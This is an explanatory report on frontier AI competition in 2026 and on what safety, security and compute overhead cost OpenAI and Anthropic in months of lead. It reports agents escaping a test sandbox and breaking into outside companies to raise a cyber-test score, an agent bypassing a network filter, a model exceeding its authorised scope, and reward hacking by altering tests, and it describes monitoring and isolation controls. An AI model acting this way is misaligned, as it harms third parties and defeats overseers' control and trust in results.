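# Frontier AI leadership and the cost of safety, security and compute

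## What a lead in frontier AI is and who holds one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4, which write software, answer questions and work through long tasks on a computer. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, and each new one takes a great deal of computing power, money and skilled labour. The companies are racing one another, and they face warnings, some from their own executives, that such systems could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or that humans could lose control of them.

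During 2026 some of these companies began to give up speed for safety. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". How much the company sacrifices by waiting six weeks, or by diverting money or chips from making models more capable, depends on how far ahead it was to begin with.

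### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A shop that pays OpenAI for access to run a customer-service bot on its website is not a frontier developer.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Frontier developers fill whole buildings with chips. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that encode the model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without having paid to train it. Some developers keep the file to themselves and sell access to the model (closed models), while others publish it for anyone to download (open-weight models).

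Three kinds of spending matter here, and each has a rough equivalent at a carmaker. Safety spending is the money, compute, staff and delay that go into preventing a model from causing harm. The carmaker's equivalent is crash tests, or a launch delayed because the brakes failed one. Security spending keeps weights and research secrets from being stolen or copied, like locks on the design office. Compute spending corresponds to the plant and its power bill. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, Anthropic spent its six weeks partly on guarding the weights and partly on alignment.

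### Three ways to measure a lead

A lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Analysts can't observe this directly because it depends on future progress, so they measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The two figures match only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did over that period.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The best models then all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch combines many benchmarks (more than fifty, according to the website Globaia) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150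 to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

A gap in points becomes a gap in months once the speed of the frontier is known. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out. One point is then worth about 26 days, and

lead in months ≈ 12 × (gap in points) ÷ 14.

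The remaining measure of a lead is the ratio of developers' compute. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so the ratio between two developers matters more than the difference. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports an estimate from the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount to the lead, each adds a little over three months.

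That exchange rate is very uncertain. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years. IFP's rate would give about 11 months.

Different measures of a lead can give very different results, as Kimi K2.6 shows. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in the table Epoch AI published that spring. The months in the last column are calculated from Epoch's dates and scores, except in the compute row, which gives IFP's estimate for the two countries' developers as a whole.

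| Yardstick | Comparison | US lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Release date of a US model that scored slightly higher | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), 18 November 2025 | 5 |
| Release date of a US model that scored slightly lower | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 8 |
| Points on the index | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), 7.8 points ahead | 6.6 |
| Ratio of compute | About 16 to 1 | 13 |

The top two rows differ because companies release models in steps. The essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that a follower's score almost never exactly matches an earlier leader's, so an analyst must count from the leader's next-higher-scoring model, count from the next-lower-scoring one, or compare smooth lines fitted to both series. Its author prefers the lines. The gap in the points row is also uncertain, because the ranges Epoch gives for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to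 167) overlap.

The compute row differs from the index because it estimates what each side could do with its own chips, while the index scores what each side has built. Chinese developers build partly on what they learn from American models.

Epoch dates models by public release, which leaves out the time a model spends inside the company before anyone outside can test it. ChinaTalk's author thinks this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out, and adds two months to correct for it. The two months are a personal estimate, but such delays do happen. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog piece hostile to the company. If a Chinese developer matched Mythos at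 the end of December, it would be six months behind counting from June, but ten counting from February.

### The gaps at the end of 2026

The gaps between the leading American companies are so small that they are hard to tell from noise. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index in mid-September with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Two points are worth about seven weeks of progress. Five weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top place with Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.1's score had therefore risen by two points between editions of the index, as much as Astra's whole lead in September. Epoch also rebuilt the index on a Bayesian statistical model during the year. Barry (2026) says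 in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but the change is another reason not to compare scores across editions.

Who holds the lead also depends on the skill being measured. In Lee's breakdown of the September scores by field, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The software score is the most relevant to concerns about AI that speeds up AI research, since most of that research is writing and running code.

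In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on a rival scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. So OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each led one of the two indexes at some point in the autumn. Meta is not far behind. Its Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index in April, less than three points below the best American model then on sale.

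Consistent with these figures, Amodei wrote in the November essay that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He has an interest in making a six-week delay look like a big sacrifice, but CA23, a critic of the company, expects Anthropic to end up with an even smaller lead, of less than a month, in the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026).

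Models now rarely hold the lead for long. GPT-4 was first on Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. According to Epoch's count, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months. Anthropic's delay is therefore nearly as long as a typical model's time in the lead.

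The US lead over China is larger and has changed less. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript from December 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months. In an Associated Press report published by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

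Many Americans nonetheless believe that China has caught up or soon will. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian attributes this belief to a habit of treating other Chinese strengths, such as abundant electricity or many engineers, as frontier capability. Qian notes that China is always months behind on the benchmarks themselves.

The third comparison is between open-weight models and the frontier, where the gap may have grown a little. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's figures put the best open-weight models three months and about seven points behind the best models overall. For the period from January 2026 to its update in May, Epoch put them four months and eight points behind the closed frontier. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The two estimates differ because, as in the table above, one counts release dates and the other converts points.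 The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the open–closed and US–China comparisons largely have the same models on the trailing side, and the two gaps are not independent findings. The four-month figure also covers only a few months of releases, while the seven-month average covers three years.

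### Why so few companies lead

The economics of frontier AI favour large developers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) made this case in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* when GPT-4 was still unchallenged. (A foundation model is a large model that its owner can adapt to many uses.) A developer must pay for pretraining compute, data, researchers and energy before it sells anything. They cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. Once the model exists, another copy costs next to nothing and a single answer costs little, so the average cost falls with every customer. For example, a training bill of $1 billion would come to $100 per customer with ten million customers and $10 with a hundred million. A newcomer has to reach a similar scale before it can match the price.

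The breadth of a model's abilities also favours a single producer. One model can plan a holiday and check a program for errors, and it is cheaper for one company to adapt a single model to both jobs than for two companies to train one each. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve at lower cost than several. They note that a single producer would be efficient on cost alone, because several companies training large models for the same tasks pay for the same work repeatedly.

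High fixed costs keep out only those who cannot pay them, so who can compete depends on access to capital and chips. According to an April 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, own more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a company that buys the same amount each quarter sees its share of new supply halve in that time. Keeping up takes access to capital on the scale of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its stock market debut in November.

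A lead in chips helps to produce a lead in talent. Vipra and Korinek observe that new entrants often have to hire from the market leaders, and that few researchers will move to a company that lags behind their present employer without a large raise. Qian's figures on China support this. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and a shortage of compute leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. Even so, companies such as DeepSeek have trained strong researchers in China.

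All of this applies less strongly a little way behind the frontier, where developers spend less on compute, many more engineers know how to do the work, and newcomers can start from published weights for free. Three years ago, Vipra and Korinek expected very few leaders and intense competition below them, which fairly describes the market today.

### What wears a lead down

What a leader in AI learns spreads to its followers. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and published it in 2017, and OpenAI turned it into the first great commercial success. ChinaTalk lists the ways a follower can learn from a leader in 2026. It can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can wait a few months and buy the same training data for a fraction of the price. It can also read research blogs, hear about a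 promising technique at a party in San Francisco, or steal the weights. Companies have responded with secrecy. After ChatGPT came out, Google began to hold back its AI papers until it had turned the work into products, and OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4. Secrecy slows the spread of knowledge but, on the evidence of the index, has not stopped it. Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the compute, yet they stay only about half as far behind as that ratio alone would imply.

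The other force is a difference in incentives. If a leader earns $10 billion a year from its current model and could earn $12 billion from a better one, the better model adds only $2 billion, because it takes customers from the leader's own product. A challenger with no sales to lose would gain the full $12 billion, so it has more reason to invest. Economists call this the replacement effect. Jennifer Reinganum built it into a formal model of innovation races in 1983. Similarly, Josh Lerner found in 1997 that disk-drive firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did.

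The replacement effect probably matters less for frontier AI than the theory suggests, as long as the race stays close. The example assumes that the leader keeps its $10 billion if it does nothing, but a company that expects a rival to overtake it within seven weeks cannot count on that. If standing still would leave it with $3 billion, the better model is worth $9 billion to it, and most of the challenger's extra incentive disappears. The effect would be stronger for a company a year or more ahead, which could hold back a finished model with less risk. In some models of such races, firms that fall far enough behind stop trying, so the leader's safety then comes from their giving up rather than from its own effort.

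### A few leaders, or one

A market can be concentrated without any one firm dominating it. Boeing and Airbus have shared the market for large airliners for decades and have traded first place more than once. When Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023, GPT-4 had led for six months, and one firm seemed to dominate frontier AI. GPT-4 lost the lead five months later, and no company has since held it for nearly as long.

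However, counting models overstates how often the lead passes between companies. Globaia, using Epoch's data, finds that the record has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since March 2023. The Decoder's count of 17 covers changes of model and starts a year later. The two counts end on different dates, but the difference suggests that companies several times overtook their own earlier models. A company can therefore keep the lead for longer than any one of its models.

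AI that helps to build its successor could turn a narrow lead into a lasting one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, WPXI reported. According to Epoch, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured by cost, has been doubling roughly every month. Vipra and Korinek had already written that if models could improve themselves even a little, lasting advantages would go only to incumbents that made still larger investments up front.

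Whether the lead then grows or shrinks depends on who speeds up. If the leader is two points ahead and both companies improve by 14 points a year, the follower is about seven weeks behind. If both double their pace, the follower covers those two points in under four weeks, so the lead in time halves. If only the leader doubles its pace, it is nine points ahead after six months, and the follower needs nearly eight months to make that up at its old speed. The reports on Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the top companies are speeding up together, and Google's return to within reach of the top in October is consistent with that. But a company that keeps its best model in-house for several months and uses it to develop the next one could still pull away before any public index showed it.

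## What safety and security work now costs the leading developers

Safety and security work takes compute, staff and time at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies hold products back from customers because of it. Most of the burdens they disclosed in 2026 followed an incident in July. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its training.

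Safety and security costs rose again on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The costs therefore start earlier and recur with every later model that reaches that level.

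### Compute

The most specific figure for compute comes from OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model without changing its weights. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems that use more compute per case. The overhead therefore depends on how much inference OpenAI monitors and how often the detectors flag a case.

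The 20% applies to only part of what OpenAI does with its chips. The company requires the monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August it has also required it whenever Astra uses tools. Pretraining falls outside these rules. Even a reinforcement-learning run is only partly inference, because the model first attempts tasks and the developer then spends more compute on updating the weights. For the company as a whole,

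overhead as a share of all compute = 0.2 × (monitored inference as a share of all compute).

Monitoring would add 6% to OpenAI's total compute if monitored inference took up 30% of that total, and 2% if it took up 10%. OpenAI did not give the actual share in the post, and it warned that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

Some of the coverage inflated the number. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* equated the 20% with a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high even for a cluster that runs only monitored inference. If 100 chips did the work, another 20 would monitor it, so monitoring would take a sixth of the 120 chips. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) correctly described the 20% as an addition to the compute cost of whatever the system covers. It also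 reported that OpenAI will absorb this cost rather than bill customers for it.

OpenAI also spent compute investigating what happened in July. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts estimated the cost of that compute at $4 million to $15 million, although nobody outside the company knows the full amount. Even the upper estimate is less than a sixth of the $100 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

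The public has only descriptions of the rest of the compute bill. Altman said in an interview, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no percentage. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called allocating compute the hardest problem at OpenAI, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). He leaves decisions about research compute to two colleagues, "Mark or Jakob".

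Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, but she gives no price for them. The clusters are mainly meant to prevent theft of the weights and the company's methods. They may cost more than their chips alone if Anthropic cannot freely use their spare capacity for other jobs.

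### Staff

Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. In November it began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur.

Safety and security staff cost Anthropic little compared with the money it has raised. If 100 employees each cost $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $100 million a year, about an eighth of one per cent of the $81 billion from its stock market debut. The larger loss is the work these employees would otherwise have done. They come from the teams that make models more capable, and Anthropic cannot quickly hire replacements who know its systems as well.

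Much of their new work is ordinary engineering. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which its model Claude helps to write. It is also improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Before it adds a significant new algorithm to training, it now assesses whether the change would make the model less safe or harder to monitor. The 18,000 fixes are largely a one-time backlog, though new software will bring new flaws. The assessments will keep taking researchers' time as long as the company develops new algorithms.

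OpenAI described "substantial engineering work" without saying how many people it took. Its engineers isolated the programs that run code written by a model, cut riskier work off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker could exploit. They then had to move each research workload into the new environment. The migration will end, but responding to the monitoring system's alerts is a permanent duty. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

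### Calendar time

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one by one. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold then, and OpenAI gave no date for starting it.

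The two-week figure covers only part of the lost time. On 18 August OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to the stricter environment, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier that month that the company was also testing more slowly while it upgraded its security. But Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, so the two weeks without one kind of training did not stop all progress.

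OpenAI paused work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted that run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would do so only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A commenter on the forum LessWrong later said, without giving a source, that OpenAI's autumn slowdown lasted about as long as Anthropic's six weeks.

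On 19 August, Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. In a post on 31 August, however, the company disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It later moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, its longest disclosed delay in training. Amodei has said that no security or safety incident prompted the decision.

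Anthropic's announcement does not specify the exact length of that delay. Moving from mid-November to 1 January would be a delay of a little over six weeks, while moving from the start of November to the end of January would be a delay of 13. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October and quoted by Tech Trenches, gave a less precise figure of "more than a month". The delay will last at least six weeks, and its final length depends on when Anthropic judges its safeguards good enough.

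Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but may use it for safety, alignment and security work. Researchers can still use the previous model, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given.

The burden of the wait depends on how often it applies. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished a qualifying model every 48 days, the restriction would be in force nearly 30% of the time. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. A developer working at the same rate would then finish each model's successor before it could start using the model for capability research.

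A delay in one training run does not leave its chips idle. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be spending the time and compute on their later training. In that case the delay would partly match the normal development schedule. Even if Anthropic postponed a run that was ready to start, it could use the chips for other work. Adding the value of the chips to the six-week delay would count part of the same cost twice.

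### Withheld products

Holding back a finished model costs a company revenue, but it can still use the model internally. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Anthropic also held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

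The end date of the Mythos delay depends on which version is counted. Axios reported that the model released in June was a safer version of Mythos. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* still described Mythos as not yet released to the public. Anthropic is also holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improve.

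OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra only a limited release in September because of its cyber capabilities. Later that month it shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI can still sell the restricted Astra to some customers, but the shelved model will bring in no revenue until the company fixes or replaces it.

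Some of the year's delays should not count as costs of safety and security work, because the companies did not choose them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls. The government also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These delays cost the companies sales much as voluntary ones would, but they are weak evidence of how much a developer is willing to give up for safety.

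### The bill by item

Google, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Coverage of the 2026 slowdowns has given no figures for compute, staff or delay at Google or xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that both companies joined Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia in promising the White House to "self-police" AI development. The promise does not show how much Google and xAI spend on safety and security, though the lack of figures does not mean they spend nothing.

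The table lists the developers' main voluntary costs in 2026. A one-off cost ends when the company finishes the work or lifts the restriction, though a similar cost may follow.

| Date (2026) | Developer and item | Type of cost | One-off or recurring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic: Mythos held back | Withheld product | One-off | Tech Trenches |
| July–August | OpenAI: investigation of the July attack, $4–15 million (outside estimate) | Compute | One-off | Fortune |
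| August | OpenAI: two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Time | One-off | OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI: monitoring, about 20% of the inference compute it covers | Compute | Recurring | OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI: isolation and testing of research systems | Staff, time | Migration one-off, testing recurring | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic: several-week pause in riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Time | One-off | Anthropic |
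| September | OpenAI: limited release of GPT-6 Astra | Withheld product | One-off | The Straits Times |
| September | OpenAI: pause in training and tool use for its most capable models | Time | One-off | Press Trust of India |
| September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Withheld product | One-off | Reuters |
| September | Meta: Muse delayed | Withheld product | One-off | ETV Bharat |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Time | One-off | StanislavKrym, quoting Amodei |
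| November | Anthropic: dozens of staff moved, then more than 100 others | Staff | Recurring while they stay | Mathur |
| November | Anthropic: 14-day wait before capability research | Time | Recurring, once per frontier model | Mathur |
| November | Anthropic: more than 18,000 security fixes | Staff | Mostly one-off | Mathur |
| November | Anthropic: restricted computing clusters | Compute, staff | Recurring | Mathur |

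The dates for Anthropic's November items are those of the announcement, and some of the work began earlier.

Most of the pauses count as one-off costs, but OpenAI had to stop work in July, August and September. David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, argues that the company fixes problems only when they emerge, which would mean more incidents and more pauses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until developers share safety standards. If either is right, a budget that treats the 2026 pauses as exceptional will be too low.

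### Why nobody can total the bill

Nearly all of these figures come from the developers themselves. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company also decides when the security and alignment work is sufficient. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that an employee would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. These arguments make an invented delay unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of its exact length, which depends on how firm the November plan was.

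Another reason for caution is that a safety team may receive far less compute than it was promised. OpenAI committed 20% of its compute to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment and that its leaders turned down the team's requests for compute. The team still published research, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only after members of the team had left.

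Markets don't provide an independent estimate either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, and Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see six weeks as a cost. But the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy it, and the two effects can't be separated from the price rise alone. Investors may also have read about the delay in the October prospectus and already allowed for it.

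Even honest figures would be hard to add up, because "safety" has no accounting definition. For example, one accountant could count all 18,000 of Anthropic's fixes as security spending, since they make the company harder to break into. Another could count none, since any large software company has to repair its systems. A third could count only the fixes Anthropic would have skipped if its models were harmless. The last method comes closest to measuring what safety costs, but it requires guessing what the company would have done otherwise.

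Some safety work also improves the product. OpenAI is changing its training to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without achieving the intended result. For example, a coding model might alter a test so that a faulty program passes. This behavior is dangerous in a powerful system, and it also makes the model less useful to customers who want working programs. If half the benefit of such research were commercial, counting all of its cost as safety spending would double the true figure. Nobody has published a way to divide the cost between safety and product development.

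Estimates of what safety work costs can also be too low. Safety budgets may not include the week a researcher spends waiting for OpenAI to move an experiment to a secure environment, or an experiment that someone abandons because it would need too many approvals. Brockman's description of a "very painful" reset of the company's processes suggests that such losses were considerable, but he did not measure them.

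Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Some ways to verify pacing are starting to appear. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, according to Amodei. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. An evaluator who could read a company's job schedules and chip logs could check when a run stopped and how much compute its monitoring used. Until the companies agreed on a definition of safety work, deciding which projects count would remain a matter of judgement.

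## How spending turns into months of lost lead

A chip that is busy monitoring one model cannot help to train the next. To express that loss in months, an analyst needs an exchange rate between compute and time, and IFP's estimates supply one. If 16 times the compute is worth a lead of 13 months, a leader that diverts a fraction d of its compute away from improving its models loses

months lost = 13 × ln(1/(1 − d)) ÷ ln 16,

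where ln is the natural logarithm. Diverting 10% of compute costs about 0.5 months, 20% about 1.0 and 50% about 3.3. If OpenAI's monitoring adds 2% to 6% to the company's total compute, as in the examples above, it costs between three and eight days.

### Why half the compute is not half the lead

The lead depends on the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, so ChinaTalk argues that a developer giving up a large share of its compute loses less ground than people expect. A leader that starts with 16 times the follower's compute and gives up half still has eight times as much. It has lost one of its four doublings, and with it a quarter of its 13-month lead.

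Each extra share of compute the leader diverts takes more off its lead. Diverting the first 10% shortens the lead by half a month, while going from 80% to 90% shortens it by 3.3 months, because that step halves the compute the leader has left. At fifteen-sixteenths, or about 94%, compute no longer gives it any lead.

Diverting a constant share of compute shortens the lead only once. Suppose the leader sets aside 20% of its compute from now on, and both sides' compute keeps growing at the same rate. The leader's compute advantage drops from 16 times to 12.8 times and stays there. At IFP's rate, the smaller advantage is worth a lead of 12 months, both next year and in five years. To lose another month every year, the leader would have to give up another fifth of its remaining compute every year.

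### Gan's arrival formula

The simple rule skips over how research turns compute into better models. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that step. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows a developer through what he calls the takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The developer splits its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. Capability research gets a share x, the research share, and capability F rises at the speed

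φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the developer's total compute, so xK is the compute it spends on research. The exponent ε sets how strongly research speed responds to that compute. The factor φ(F) is research productivity when the developer has a model of capability F to help. Better models help more with research, so φ rises with F.

Gan wants to know when a developer with a smaller research share reaches the end of the period. He divides both sides by φ(F) and adds up over the whole period. The left side then depends only on how hard the technology is, which is the same for a fast developer and a slow one. The right side is the total research effort the developer has put in. Setting the slow developer's total equal to the fast one's gives

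e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1).

The symbols and Gan's values for them are:

- T is the month in which a developer with research share x reaches the end of the period.
- T₀ is the same month for a developer at full speed, which has the research share x₀. Gan uses 18 months and 50%.
- ε is 0.5, so a developer needs four times the research compute to double its speed.
- γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, (xK)^ε, at a fixed share. Gan has compute doubling every six months. With ε at 0.5, research capacity then doubles every 12, and γ is ln 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.058.

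A developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% arrives in month 22.1 instead of month 18. The ratio x₀/x is 2, and its square root is 1.41. Research capacity grows by a factor of 2.83 over 18 months, so the right side of the formula is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. Research capacity that doubles every year takes 22.1 months to grow 3.59-fold. If the developer cuts its share to 45% instead, it arrives in about month 18.6, and if it cuts to 40%, in about month 19.3.

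These delays are short for two reasons. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute only lowers the speed to 71% of its previous level. The slower developer also owns more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that without any growth in compute, halving the research share would cause a delay of 7.5 months instead of 4.1.

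Growth in compute also makes the loss level off. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that halves its research share always has the research compute it would otherwise have had six months earlier. Its delay can therefore approach six months but never exceed it. If compute stopped growing, every milestone would take 41% longer to reach than without the cut, so the delay would keep increasing.

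The table compares Gan's results with IFP's rate and with the exchange rate from Astral Codex Ten, under which a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. The Gan column counts the diversion as a fraction of research compute, so cutting research from 50% of all compute to 45% appears as 10%.

| Compute diverted | Months lost, IFP's rate | Months lost, Astral Codex Ten's rate | Months lost, Gan's formula |
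|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.2–2.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.6–7.2 | 4.1 |

IFP's rate and Gan's formula give similar answers, but neither is a check on the other's inputs. IFP starts from how capability has scaled with compute in the past, while Gan starts from values he assumes.

### Research compute and customers' compute

The delay from moving compute into safety depends on where that compute comes from. If a developer uses 50% of its compute for research, moving 5% of its total compute from research to safety cuts research compute by a tenth and delays the developer by 0.6 months. Taking the same 5% from compute that serves customers causes no delay, because research continues at full speed.

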